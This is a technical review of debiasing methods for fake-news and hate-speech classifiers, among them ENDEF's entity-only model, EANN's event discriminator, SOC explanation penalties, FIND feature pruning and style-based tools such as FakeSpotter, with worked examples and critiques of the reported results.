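ENDEF starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. The names in a post (E) influence its text (P), and the text influences the label (Y). A second arrow runs directly from E to Y and represents the association between a name and a label regardless of the text. For example, posts about Messi had always been real. Zhu and colleagues want to keep the path through the text and remove the direct one.

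During training, name-recognition software first lists the names in each post. A small network, the entity-only model, sees only this list and outputs a logit *r*_E. The full-text model, which can be almost any existing classifier, sees the whole post, including the names, and outputs a logit *r*_P. The prediction combines them:

$$\hat y=\sigma\bigl(\alpha\,r_P+(1-\alpha)\,r_E\bigr),\qquad \alpha=0.8$$

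Here σ is the sigmoid. The researchers tried values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and 0.8 worked best. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_O+\beta\,\mathcal L_E,\qquad \beta=0.2$$

where $\mathcal L_O$ is the cross-entropy of the combined prediction and $\mathcal L_E$ that of the entity-only model by itself. The second term makes the entity-only model learn whatever the names can predict. If it already accounts for the link between "Messi" and "real", the full-text model has less error left to correct by learning that link again.

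After training, ENDEF drops the entity-only model and uses σ(*r*_P). For example, a fake post about Messi might have a full-text logit of 0.5 and an entity logit of −3. The combined logit is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−3) = −0.2, which gives a 0.45 probability that the post is fake, so the classifier would call it real. The full-text logit alone gives a probability of 0.62, so the classifier calls it fake.

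### How much of a name's influence remains

The full-text model still reads the names, so it can still rely on them. The same example shows by how much. Suppose that training has gone as far as it can, so that the entity logit matches what the names alone predict in the training data and the combined logit matches what the whole text predicts. Suppose also that the two classes are equally large and that the names and the other words are independent evidence, so their logits *e* and *c* simply add up. Then

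$$0.8\,r_P+0.2\,e=c+e\quad\Rightarrow\quad r_P=1.25\,c+e$$

The name keeps its full effect *e*, while the effect of the other words grows by a quarter, so the name's relative influence falls by only a fifth. In the example, *e* is −3 and the combined logit is −0.2, so the other words contribute 2.8 towards fake. ENDEF gives the post a 0.62 probability of being fake, whereas a classifier that did not use the name would give it 0.94.

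In practice, training stops earlier than this. The entity-only model may learn the names quickly and leave the full-text model to learn other things, in which case ENDEF would remove more than a fifth. But the loss function does not guarantee this, and Zhu and colleagues did not measure it. They could have swapped names in the test posts and counted how many verdicts changed, with and without ENDEF. *LiveFact* (2026), a benchmark for fake news detection with language models, similarly replaces the names in a claim and its accompanying evidence, then measures the share of predictions that change, called the "overturn rate".

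Subtracting the second model's output can remove more of a name's influence than dropping it does. *Evolving to the Future* (2024) trains one predictor on whole posts and another on information about the event alone, then subtracts a multiple of the second output from the first. If we apply this to names and subtract the full entity logit from the combined one, the post about Messi scores −0.2 − (−3) = 2.8, which is exactly the contribution of the other words. The multiple has to be right, because if it is too large, a name that used to appear with real news starts to count as evidence that a post is fake.

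### Results on news from 2018

Zhu and colleagues added ENDEF to five classifiers and averaged ten training runs for each. BiGRU is a relative of the LSTM, MDFEND combines several specialised sub-networks, and BERT-Emo adds measures of emotion to BERT. EANN has its own defence against event-specific cues. The scores are macro-F1:

| Classifier | Weibo | Weibo with ENDEF | GossipCop | GossipCop with ENDEF |
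|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU | 0.7172 | 0.7318 | 0.7730 | 0.7842 |
| EANN | 0.7162 | 0.7370 | 0.7926 | 0.7937 |
| BERT | 0.7601 | 0.7714 | 0.7873 | 0.7969 |
| MDFEND | 0.7051 | 0.7313 | 0.7905 | 0.7970 |
| BERT-Emo | 0.7586 | 0.7731 | 0.7912 | 0.8010 |

All ten scores rose, nine of them by a statistically significant amount, but the average gains were small, at 1.7 points on Weibo and 0.8 on GossipCop. BERT's accuracy on Weibo rose from 84.7% to 85.5%, which is 28 more correct verdicts out of 3,711. Always answering "real" would have been right 79.7% of the time.

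Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on GossipCop to its longer articles (average length 606, compared with 120 on Weibo), which offer more clues besides names. But they cut every text in both datasets to 170 tokens, so their classifiers did not process most of a typical GossipCop article. A more likely reason is that the real articles in GossipCop all come from E! Online, whose style remained a useful cue in 2018. The celebrities' links to the labels may also have changed less, but the paper has no counts for them.

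Some of the gain may come from random changes the researchers also made to the training texts, rather than from the entity-only model. They deleted or masked words in some texts and names in others, with a probability of 0.1. Hiding names at random directly discourages reliance on them, and hiding words at random is a common way to make any classifier more robust. The researchers did not test the entity-only model and the random changes separately. Training the same classifiers with only the random changes would show what the entity-only model contributes.

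They also report that the average score of fake Weibo posts rose from 0.49 to 0.58 when they added ENDEF to BERT-Emo. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because dropping the entity-only model would raise the scores of borderline posts whether they are fake or real, and the researchers show scores only for fake posts. A quarter of the training posts are fake, so the entity-only model should output about ln(2,561/7,660), or −1.1, for a post whose names are uninformative. If the combined logit for such a post is 0, the full-text logit has to be 0.27, which is a probability of 0.57.

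A shift of that kind could also affect macro-F1, because it changes how many posts the classifier labels as fake. Moving all the scores up equally doesn't change the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen fake post scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. The AUC rose for every classifier on both datasets, by between 0.4 and 1.9 points, so ENDEF with its random changes did improve the ranking of posts.

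### Ten months of live data

Zhu and colleagues then tried the classifiers on ten months of data from their own Chinese detection system in 2021. It contained 30,977 real items and 774 fake ones. Business rules prevented them from publishing the scores themselves, so they give only relative changes:

| Classifier | Macro-F1 | F1 for fake items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU | +2.56% | +6.45% | +2.02% |
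| EANN | +0.57% | +3.26% | −0.77% |
| BERT | +0.60% | +1.12% | +0.57% |
| MDFEND | +2.57% | +5.50% | +2.02% |
| BERT-Emo | +0.68% | +2.44% | +0.78% |

These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting scores. If BERT's F1 for fake items had been 0.40, a gain of 1.12% would have raised it to 0.404. EANN's small drop in accuracy could matter a good deal because there are 40 real items for every fake one. If EANN was right 95% of the time, a relative loss of 0.77% would mean about 230 more mistakes in a collection with only 774 fake items.

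The combination of BERT-Emo and ENDEF performed best, and the researchers deployed it in a system that handles thousands of suspicious items a day. Only the full-text model runs after training, so the combination needs no more computation in use than the original classifier.

### EANN: training a network to forget the event

EANN (event adversarial neural network) addresses the same problem without a list of names. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018) designed it to classify posts about breaking news before anyone has checked any posts about the event. They argued that ordinary classifiers learn features specific to past events, which cause errors on new ones.

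Their network has three parts. A feature extractor turns the post and its image into a list of numbers. From these numbers, a detector predicts whether the post is fake, and an event discriminator tries to guess which event it is about. The detector and the discriminator each learn to reduce their own error. The extractor learns to help the detector and hinder the discriminator, by minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\text{final}}=\mathcal L_d-\lambda\,\mathcal L_e$$

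where $\mathcal L_d$ is the detector's error, $\mathcal L_e$ is the discriminator's, and λ is 1. In practice, a step called gradient reversal flips the sign of the discriminator's correction before it reaches the extractor.

Suppose increasing the extractor's response to "Messi" would lower the detector's error at a rate of 0.3 and the discriminator's at a rate of 0.5, because the name shows that the post is about the World Cup. The quantity to be minimised would change at a rate of −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2, so training would weaken the response. A phrase such as "share before they delete this" might help the detector just as much but reveal little about the event, so training would strengthen the response to it.

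Wang and colleagues tested EANN on events that were absent from training. Adding the discriminator raised accuracy from 64.8% to 71.5% on Twitter posts and from 79.5% to 82.7% on Weibo posts. The gain was larger on the Twitter data, where over 70% of the posts concerned a single event. However, the real Weibo posts came from authoritative sources such as the Xinhua news agency, while the fake ones came from Weibo's system for reporting rumours. The discriminator penalises only features that reveal the event, so the network could still recognise Xinhua's style.

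In later comparisons with ENDEF, Zhu and colleagues used versions of EANN that left out the images and had the discriminator predict the year of publication instead of the event. This discourages the classifier from relying on words that reveal the year. "Trump" may be such a word, but posts mention Beijing every year, so that name reveals little about the date. The discriminator would therefore have done little to suppress "Beijing", even though the share of posts mentioning it that were fake fell from 51% to 32%.

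### Comparisons since 2022

Sheng and two other members of Zhu's team took part in a new comparison two years later. Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Actor, Good Advisor*, built EANN and ENDEF on the same BERT model and tested them on time-ordered splits of GossipCop and Weibo21, another Weibo collection. They also introduced ARG, which gives the classifier a large language model's comments on each item. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FACTGUARD*, later used the same two datasets for a method that also draws on a language model. The scores are again macro-F1:

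| Method | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.753 | 0.765 |
| EANN, with year labels | 0.754 | 0.763 |
| ENDEF | 0.765 | 0.768 |
| ARG | 0.784 | 0.790 |
| FACTGUARD | 0.801 | 0.805 |

ENDEF's gain of 1.2 points on Weibo21 is close to BERT's 1.1 on the original Weibo data, so the result on Chinese posts has held up in a second test. On GossipCop the gain shrank from 1.0 to 0.3, and the model classified only about four more of the 1,258 test articles correctly. EANN made practically no difference on either dataset.

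The figures that He and colleagues report for BERT, EANN and ENDEF come from the 2024 paper, so they are not a further replication. *Bridging Thoughts and Words* (2025) still uses EANN and ENDEF as standard baselines. The newer methods score higher, but they give the classifier extra information, so this does not show that they rely less on names.

EANN has done better in another study. *Out-of-distribution Evidence-aware Fake News Detection via Dual Adversarial Debiasing* (2023) applied it to four classifiers that compare claims with evidence, training them on claims from one fact-checking site and testing them on claims from another. EANN consistently improved the classifiers, but on two of them no existing method produced a gain of more than about 1%.

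Changing the names themselves has produced gains of similar size. Murayama and colleagues, who had described the problem as "diachronic bias" a year before ENDEF, trained BERT on fact-checked claims from 2012–2015 and tested it on claims from 2016–2018. Accuracy rose from 63.9% with the original text to 67.1% when they replaced people's names with each person's office or, failing that, occupation, and deleted the names of places, organisations and other things.

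### Learning the new link

ENDEF and EANN are designed to make a classifier ignore links that may change. In *Learn over Past, Evolve for Future*, Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2023) instead try to keep up with the changes. They observed that news on a given topic can follow a pattern over time, so they forecast which topics are coming and adjust the training to suit them. This may help with topics that return regularly, but a classifier can't determine whether stories about Messi will be true from a forecast that he will be in the news during a World Cup.

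*Fake News Detection Through Graph-based Neural Networks* (2023), a survey, suggests continual retraining on fresh news, but this can be slow to work. With one fake and 28 real posts naming Trump in the old data, and two thirds of new ones fake, a bag-of-words weight for his name would reach zero only after 81 new labelled posts naming him, more than half the number of labelled posts in the 2018 data. For Messi, with eight old posts, about ten new ones would be enough. Giving recent posts more weight, or discarding old ones, would speed this up.

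A classifier can also adapt to a new event from a handful of labelled posts. *Multimodal Emergent Fake News Detection via Meta Neural Process Networks* (2021) argues that EANN cannot do this because it learns only what events have in common. But fact-checkers need time to produce even a handful of labels, and until then a classifier trained on the old posts would still treat "Trump" as a sign that a post is real.

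## Words for migrants and other groups: correcting the model through its explanations

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a word as a spurious cue can try to correct it without new labels. One method penalises the classifier during training whenever an explainer gives that word a large attribution. Another shows people what each part of a trained network responds to and lets them switch off the parts they judge irrelevant. There is little evidence that misinformation classifiers rely on words for migrants, although these words seem an obvious use for both methods because so many rumours are about migrants.

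### The evidence on "migrant" and "refugee"

There is no well-documented case of a misinformation classifier that treats "migrant", "refugee", "immigrant" or their equivalents in German, Italian, Spanish or Polish as signs of falsehood. The closest example is in *Is it Fake?* (2021), which describes classifiers for South African and American news that used racial expressions and swear words to separate fake articles from real ones, though not in every article.

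A second hint comes from the logistic regression that Bašić and colleagues trained on NELA articles. The word "illegal" ranks between 12th and 20th among its strongest features, though it is not in SHAP's top 50. The paper does not report which label the word favors, and "illegal" can describe drugs as well as immigrants. But there is reason to suspect a link with immigration. In *Machine-Learning media bias*, D'Alonzo and Tegmark (2021) trained a program to guess from phrase frequencies which of about a hundred newspapers had published an article. "Illegal immigrant" and "undocumented immigrant" were among the phrases that helped. NELA gives every article its outlet's label, so a classifier could learn to use an outlet's usual term for migrants as a cue to reliability.

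False stories about migrants are common enough to create a cue. According to *HoaxItaly* (2020), most of the ten most active Italian disinformation sites on Twitter published hoaxes that usually involved immigrants, refugees and national safety. The false stories examined in *Fakten statt Fakes*, a study by the German think tank SNV, were mainly about refugees and crime. But a classifier can learn the cue only if true texts in the same dataset mention migrants less often, which depends on how the compilers chose those texts.

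*DeFaktS* (Ashraf, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2024) collected German tweets on 129 topics, including immigrants, before annotators labelled 11,776 of them real and 8,232 fake. Both classes came from the same keyword searches, which should weaken the cue. But the annotators looked for signs such as sensational or emotional language and did not check the claims, so "immigrants" could still be associated with the fake label if most tweets on the subject were heated. Thibault and colleagues did not flag this dataset in their keyword check, but 40 words cannot cover 129 topics. Counting the labels under each topic would be more informative.

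Guessing which label a cue predicts is also risky. Thibault and colleagues found that "terrorism" and "radical" always appeared with the label "true" in TruthSeeker2023.

For hate speech, the link with words for migrants is much clearer. *Right-wing German Hate Speech on Twitter* (2019) lists "Flüchtlinge" (refugees) among the 250 words most skewed towards hateful tweets, where it occurs 979 times. *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online* (2020) reports that variants of "migrant", "immigrant" and "asylum seeker" are typical of tweets that a German classifier labelled as hate. Neither result shows that a classifier would flag a neutral sentence about refugees. The best evidence for this mistake concerns other groups.

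### Averaging a word's effect over many contexts

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the American far right. Annotators had marked 2,027 of the posts as hate speech. The classifier also flagged a *New York Times* sentence about many Africans' fear of ethnic hatred among black people.

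To find out which group words mattered, the researchers trained a bag-of-words model on the same posts and picked 25 words from its strongest features. The list includes "muslim", "jews", "black", "gay", "mexican" and "africans", but no word for migrants or refugees.

They then measured each word's importance in BERT with an explainer called sampling and occlusion, or SOC. A language model replaces the words around the chosen word with other plausible ones, several times over. For each version, SOC records how much the classifier's score falls when a blank symbol takes the place of the chosen word. The importance is the average fall:

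$$\phi(w)=\mathbb E_{c}\bigl[s(c,w)-s(c,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

Here *c* is a sampled context, *s* is the classifier's hate score in logits, and ∅ is the blank. In an invented example, the original sentence is "Refugees opened a bakery", and the language model might produce "Refugees stole a car" and "Refugees joined a choir". If blanking out "refugees" lowers the score by 3 in the first and by 1 in the second, the word's importance is the average, 2. Occlusion alone, which the researchers also tried, would blank out the word only in the original sentence.

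### A penalty on the explanation

SOC's importance values are differentiable, meaning that training can calculate how a small change to the network would alter them. Kennedy and colleagues could therefore add them to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L'+\alpha\sum_{w\in x\cap S}\phi(w)^2$$

$\mathcal L'$ is the usual classification error, *S* is the list of group words, and the sum covers the listed words that occur in the text *x*. The strength α was 0.1 or 1. Because the importance is squared, the penalty applies to both positive and negative values and grows faster as they get larger. With α at 0.1, an importance of 1 adds 0.1 to the loss and an importance of 2 adds 0.4.

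The effect is easy to calculate for a bag-of-words model, in which a word's importance is its weight. Suppose that 950 out of 1,000 posts containing "migrants" are fake and no other word is predictive. Without a penalty, the weight is 2.9, as it was for "5G", and a post containing the word has a 0.95 probability of being fake. With α at 0.1, the weight falls to about 1.05 and the probability to 0.74. With α at 1, the weight falls to about 0.2 and the probability to 0.55.

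The researchers sampled only five contexts during training, each made by replacing words within a window of five. Even so, each pass through the data took about four times as long as in ordinary training.

### False positives on newspaper text

For an external test, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* texts that contained the 25 words in equal proportions. They assumed none of the texts was hateful, apart from quotations, so they counted every flag as a false positive. They compared the penalty with deleting the listed words from all texts, both in training and in use.

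Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, later repeated most of the experiment with the original code. F1 in the table is for hate speech on 1,586 test posts from Gab, and the false-positive rates follow from the reported accuracies on newspaper text:

| Treatment of the 25 words | F1, original | False positives, original | F1, replication | False positives, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
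| None | 67.9 | 22.2% | 60.1 | 29.5% |
| Deletion | 63.4 | 10.2% | 57.8 | 15.7% |
| Penalty on occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 10.6% | 56.5 | 9.8% |
| Penalty on SOC, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% | 64.2 | 25.4% |
| Penalty on SOC, α = 1 | 66.7 | 9.9% | not reported | not reported |

In the original experiment, the strong SOC penalty cut false positives by more than half, from about 2,780 texts to 1,240, and lowered F1 by 1.2 points. Scores varied by about three points between training runs, so the drop could be due to chance. Deletion reduced false positives just as much but found 60% of the hateful posts, compared with 69% for the strong penalty.

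With the strong penalty, the classifier produced fewer false positives on newspaper text, but not because it flagged less of everything. It flagged about 400 Gab posts with the penalty and about 355 without it, based on the reported precision and recall. Most of the extra flags were wrong. False positives among Gab's 1,214 harmless posts rose from roughly 107 to 143, so the penalty seems to have replaced some mistakes with others.

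The list of important words fits that reading. After training with the penalty, "blamed" and "infection" moved into SOC's top 20, and Kennedy and colleagues take such words as a sign that the model had learned from the context of group words. But the top 20 also included "stayed", which rose by 5,606 places, "alive" and "ought", which have no obvious connection to hatred.

The replication supports the method only in part. On Gab, the weak penalty again lowered false positives a little and raised F1. On a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, Kennedy and colleagues had reported that false positives fell from 7.7% to 4.6% with the strong penalty, but Purohit and colleagues found a slight rise, from 8.1% to 9.1%. There was less to correct on Stormfront, so variation between runs could easily hide a small effect.

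The penalty also did not consistently help a classifier recognise hate speech on a site it had not been trained on. With α at 1, F1 fell from 42.8 to 39.2 for a classifier trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, but rose from 53.8 to 56.8 for one trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab.

### When the penalty is met and the shortcut remains

A penalty on one word can leave the model relying on a related word instead. Suppose "asylum" occurs in the same 1,000 posts as "migrants", but only "migrants" is on the list. Training can move the whole weight of 2.9 to "asylum". The penalty is then zero, and the classification error is as low as before. An explainer would correctly show that "migrants" no longer matters, but every one of these posts would still get a probability of 0.95 and be flagged.

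Real words overlap less neatly, and Kennedy and colleagues' rankings contain some evidence against a takeover by unlisted words. "Mosques" and "muhammad" were not on their list, yet they fell by 260 and 635 places. BERT represents related words in similar ways, so reducing the model's reliance on "muslim" probably reduced its reliance on related words too. But these are only two words, and the rankings come from the same explainer whose scores training had pushed towards zero. The newspaper test is independent of the explainer, but all its texts were chosen because they contained the 25 listed words. A shortcut based on "refugees" could therefore have gone undetected in both the rankings and the newspaper test.

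The averaging in SOC leaves a second gap, because opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose "migrants" adds 2 to the score when the surrounding words mention crime and subtracts 2 when they don't, and half of the sampled contexts mention crime. The average effect is 0, so there is no penalty, but a true report about migrants who were robbed still gets the extra 2. Penalising the average of the squared effects, which is 4 here, instead of the square of the average would close this gap.

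Preventing a hate speech classifier from combining a group word with its context would have a drawback. The surrounding words show whether "black" is part of an insult or a news report, and Kennedy and colleagues want the model to use the word and its context together. They suggest that their penalty may preserve more accuracy than deletion does because it still allows this.

### FIND: switching off parts of the network

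*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) does not need a list of words. It uses small convolutional networks similar to those of O'Brien and colleagues, with 30 filters for phrases of two, three or four words. Each filter's strongest response in a text is one feature.

For each feature, the software collects the phrases that produced the strongest response in each training text and displays them as a word cloud, with larger type for stronger responses. Ten crowdworkers then say which label the cloud suggests, if any. If the majority answer differs from the label that the feature supports in the network, the researchers switch the feature off by setting its weights to zero:

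$$p=\text{softmax}\bigl((W\odot Q)f+b\bigr)$$

*f* is the list of features, *W* and *b* are the last layer's numbers, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. *Q* is a grid of ones, except for zeros in the columns of the disabled features, and ⊙ multiplies *W* and *Q* entry by entry. Finally, they retrain the last layer on the original data and leave the filters unchanged.

People judged the word clouds fairly well. In a trial with restaurant reviews, switching off the ten features that workers rated most relevant lowered macro-F1 from 0.732 to 0.676, while switching off the ten they rated least relevant raised it to 0.743.

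The researchers also tried the method on the messages about Christianity and atheism that Ribeiro and colleagues had used. The features for atheism responded to names such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider. Workers voted to switch off about 14 of the 30 features. Macro-F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the original messages and rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on Ribeiro and colleagues' web pages. With clothing reviews, which had no such obvious cues, workers voted to remove six features, and scores rose by less than a point on reviews of music and of mixed products.

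Words for groups were harder to handle. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses' and abusive tweets from harmless ones. In both datasets, gender was correlated with the label. The false-positive gap in the table is the sum of two differences from the overall false-positive rate, one for texts mentioning men and one for texts mentioning women. The false-negative gap is calculated the same way.

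| Task | Who chose the features | Switched off | Macro-F1 | Gap in false positives | Gap in false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | original network | 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Surgeon or nurse | crowdworkers | 11.3 | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Surgeon or nurse | one strict annotator | 12 | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Abusive tweets | original network | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
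| Abusive tweets | crowdworkers | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
| Abusive tweets | one strict annotator | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

On the abusive tweets, the crowdworkers made the bias worse. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". Workers saw the abuse and kept these features, although they had been told not to treat gender words as evidence. A single annotator then switched off every feature with a gender word in it, whatever else it detected. That reduced both gaps slightly but lowered macro-F1 by four points.

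FIND also becomes laborious with larger networks. At ten judgements per feature, 30 features need 300 judgements, while the 768 features in the standard BERT model would need 7,680. Large networks may also store the same information in several places. When the researchers switched off two thirds of the features in a bidirectional LSTM, macro-F1 on restaurant reviews fell by less than five points. If a cue is spread across several features, those left on can still carry it, and retraining the last layer may give them more weight.

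### From hate speech to misinformation

Both methods would run on a misinformation classifier without technical changes, but the test used to evaluate them would be harder to reuse. The *New York Times* is a convenient source of non-hateful text, but a misinformation classifier that recognised the newspaper's style would pass the same test even if it relied on the word "refugees" in other texts. Testing a misinformation classifier would therefore require true and false texts about migrants from the same kinds of source.

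The remaining words are also less useful for detecting misinformation than for detecting hate speech. Once a hate speech classifier stops using "Muslim" as a cue, the insults in the sentence are still good evidence of hate. But nothing in the sentence "The city housed 400 refugees in hotels" settles whether it is true. A penalty can stop a misinformation classifier from using "refugees", but training will then put more weight on whatever else separates the classes, which may be another topic word or a publisher's style.

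Listing every word to penalize is also difficult. *Placing M-Phasis on the Plurality of Hate* (2022) used eight French search terms to find articles about migration, from "étrangers" (foreigners) to "demandeur d'asile" (asylum seeker). The German list had one more, because German has an older and a newer word for refugee, "Flüchtling" and "Geflüchtete". If only one of the two were penalized, the classifier could rely on the other instead. It can also use nationalities as a substitute for any of these terms. *Hate speech toward migrants on a citizen reporting platform concentrates in neighborhoods* (2026) describes a Spanish-language hate speech classifier whose developers masked nationality words during both training and use to keep it from associating them with hate speech.

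FIND has an advantage here because it starts from what the network has learned. A filter that responds to "refugees" will often respond to "migrants" and "asylum seekers" as well, and all three would appear in one word cloud. But, as with the abusive tweets, workers would probably keep a filter whose cloud is full of phrases like "migrants attack", because those phrases look typical of fake news. Asking workers whether the same phrases could appear in an accurate report might help.

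Changing the data avoids both the list and the vote. *Similarity Detection Pipeline for Crawling a Topic Related Fake News Corpus* (2020) describes a German collection whose compilers first matched fake articles by hand with true articles on the same subject, then built software to find more. If every false story about refugees has a true counterpart, the word "Flüchtlinge" alone doesn't help a classifier tell them apart, although the outlet still can unless the compilers match outlets too.

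### Who is harmed by a false flag

Nobody appears to have measured how often misinformation classifiers flag true reports about migrants. *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (2022) offers a way to think about the harm by distinguishing the sources of information, the people who seek it and the people it is about. Migrants can belong to all three groups. If a platform hides an accurate post about a deadline for asylum applications, the people who miss the deadline are mostly migrants. A small outlet that writes mainly about migration would collect far more flags than a general newspaper with the same accuracy. Flags on accurate reports of crimes by migrants would also do damage by giving readers reason to think the platform suppresses the subject.

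Hate speech research does have figures on unequal flagging. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), one classifier labelled about 11% of tweets in a "black-aligned" collection as hate speech and almost 18% as abusive, compared with 6% and 8% of "white-aligned" tweets. These percentages cover all flagged tweets, so they do not show how many were flagged by mistake.

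Error rates can also mislead if the texts about each group differ. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. When the test used the same sentences for every group, the excess error rate for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.2 to 7.8). A fair test for migrants would likewise compare sentences such as "Migrants opened 40 shops last year" and "Pensioners opened 40 shops last year", with evidence that both are true.

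Reducing false flags can harm the same people in another way. When Kennedy and colleagues deleted the group words, their classifier missed about 25 more of the 372 hateful posts in the Gab test. A misinformation classifier that can no longer use the word "refugees" may similarly miss more invented stories about crimes by refugees. *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* counts such misses as a harm to the people the false claims are about. Developers who repair a classifier this way should therefore measure both the share of true texts about migrants that it flags and the share of false ones that it misses.

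## Style-based and language-model classifiers

The repairs so far try to weaken the influence of some of the words a classifier uses. Developers can instead leave out the words and give the classifier only features of the writing style, such as sentence length and emotional tone. Such a classifier cannot learn to associate "5G" with the fake label. But style can correlate with the label in the training data just as topic can, so this approach may replace one kind of spurious cue with another.

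### Classifiers that leave out topic words

In *A Topic-Agnostic Approach for Identifying Fake News Pages* (2019), Castelo, Almeida and colleagues described each web page with about 160 numbers. They counted parts of speech, calculated readability scores and measured the share of words in psychological categories such as anger. They also used the page's code to count advertisements and check whether the page named an author. On 14,240 pages of political news from 2013 to 2018, their classifier was right 83% of the time. An earlier classifier that also used words and phrases, and needed about 800,000 numbers per page, was right 76% of the time. When the researchers trained both classifiers on celebrity stories and tested them on news about the 2016 election, theirs was right 70% of the time and the earlier one 59%.

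These features reveal less about a page's topic than about its publisher. Castelo and colleagues gave every page the label of its website, and a website normally uses one template for all its pages, so the number of advertisements can help identify the site. Their ordinary cross-validation put pages from the same site in both training and test sets. A classifier using only the features from the page's code was right 71% of the time. Some of the psychological categories also measure topic. One counts words about health, and it would work much like a topic word in a collection full of medical hoaxes.

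Przybyla tested for publishers as well as topics, using 103,219 pages from 18 trusted outlets and 205 sites that PolitiFact had listed as fake or as impostors. The style-based classifier used sequences of parts of speech and the frequencies of 182 categories of words. Przybyla compared it with three classifiers that read the words themselves. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Classifier | Random split | New topics | New outlets |
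|---|---|---|---|
| Style features | 92.7 | 91.7 | 81.0 |
| Neural network that scores each sentence | 89.9 | 89.2 | 82.5 |
| Bag of words | 99.1 | 98.9 | 70.8 |
| BERT | 99.8 | 99.7 | 79.6 |

The bag-of-words model lost only 0.3 points on new topics but 28 on new outlets, so ignoring topic addressed a problem that was barely present in this collection. The style-based classifier lost less on new outlets, 12 points, but finished only 1.4 points ahead of BERT. With 18 trusted outlets divided among five test sets, one or two unusual outlets could account for a difference of that size. Przybyla suspects that the style-based classifier had partly learned the styles of individual outlets, along with leftover page elements such as invitations to share an article.

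The classifier that performed best on new outlets used words as input. It scored each sentence separately and averaged the scores, so a single mention of the outlet's name could not determine the classification.

All these labels apply to whole outlets, so a classifier may score well by recognising how unreliable outlets write, whether or not an article is false. In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2018) could test for falsehood separately because BuzzFeed journalists had checked each of the 1,627 articles they used. Style distinguished extremely one-sided news from mainstream news with an F1 of 0.78, but the F1 for fake news was 0.46, and the researchers concluded that style-based detection of fake news does not work. Of the 299 fake articles, 97% were also extremely one-sided, so a style-based classifier could catch most of them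 by detecting partisanship, but it would also flag accurate partisan articles. The collection covers only nine publishers, so the result might differ elsewhere. In *Cross-Domain Failures of Fake News Detection*, Janicka, Pszona and Wawer used four datasets and found that models based on style and vocabulary did about 20% worse when tested on a dataset they were not trained on.

### FakeSpotter: nineteen ratings and a logistic regression

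In *FakeSpotter*, Spitale and Germani (2026) revived the idea, using a language model to judge style. They hold that misleading texts on any subject share "structural fingerprints", such as a threatening antagonist or confusing correlation with causation. Their tool is meant to estimate the risk that a misleading text will spread, though they trained it on texts labelled true or false.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rates each text on 19 scales from 0 to 1. It does this three times, and the tool averages the ratings. A logistic regression then combines them, much as a bag-of-words model combines words:

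$$\text{risk}=100\cdot\sigma\left(b+\sum_k\beta_k\,\frac{r_k-m_k}{s_k}\right)$$

Here *r*ₖ is the average rating on scale *k*, *m*ₖ and *s*ₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that rating in the training data, *β*ₖ is the learned weight, *b* is a constant and σ is the sigmoid. There are separate regressions for texts of up to 80 words and for longer texts.

For short texts, the features with the largest weights are references that support a claim (−1.09), confusion of correlation with causation (+1.03) and internal contradictions (+0.84). For long texts, they are references that challenge a claim (−1.46) and emotional language (+1.18). If a long text's rating for emotional language went up by one standard deviation and nothing else changed, its risk would rise from 50 to about 76, whether it was an earthquake survivor's truthful account or an invented one.

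Spitale and Germani used 764 texts. Most were social media posts that they had collected and labelled themselves, mainly from Twitter and LinkedIn, and the rest were articles from the PolitiFact part of FakeNewsNet. They set aside a random fifth for testing. The tool was right on 121 of these 153 texts, or 79%, with a macro-F1 of 0.788 for short texts and 0.793 for long ones. With a sample of this size, the accuracy is uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

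The tool was meant to handle unforeseen subjects, which a random split cannot test. Spitale and Germani did not try it on another dataset or on held-out topics or outlets. They acknowledge that the labels are also a concern because no independent annotators checked them. If the researchers were more likely to label emotional posts without references as false, the regression would have learned that tendency.

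The tool also relies on content more than its description suggests. One of the 19 ratings is the language model's direct judgement of whether the text is false or misleading, and in long texts it has the third-largest weight (+1.08). This rating correlates strongly with the one for confusing correlation with causation (0.84 in short texts and 0.87 in long ones). Such a correlation is to be expected, since a model trained on many debunkings of the 5G theory will identify a causal error in "5G causes coronavirus" partly because it has learned that the claim is wrong. It would not have that knowledge about a new rumour.

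The other ratings seem to help. The regression and the direct judgement gave the same verdict on 122 test texts and were right on 99 of them. They disagreed on the other 31, where the regression was right 22 times. The direct judgement alone would therefore have been right on 108 texts (71%), compared with 121 for the whole tool, although a better cut-off for the direct judgement might have closed part of the gap.

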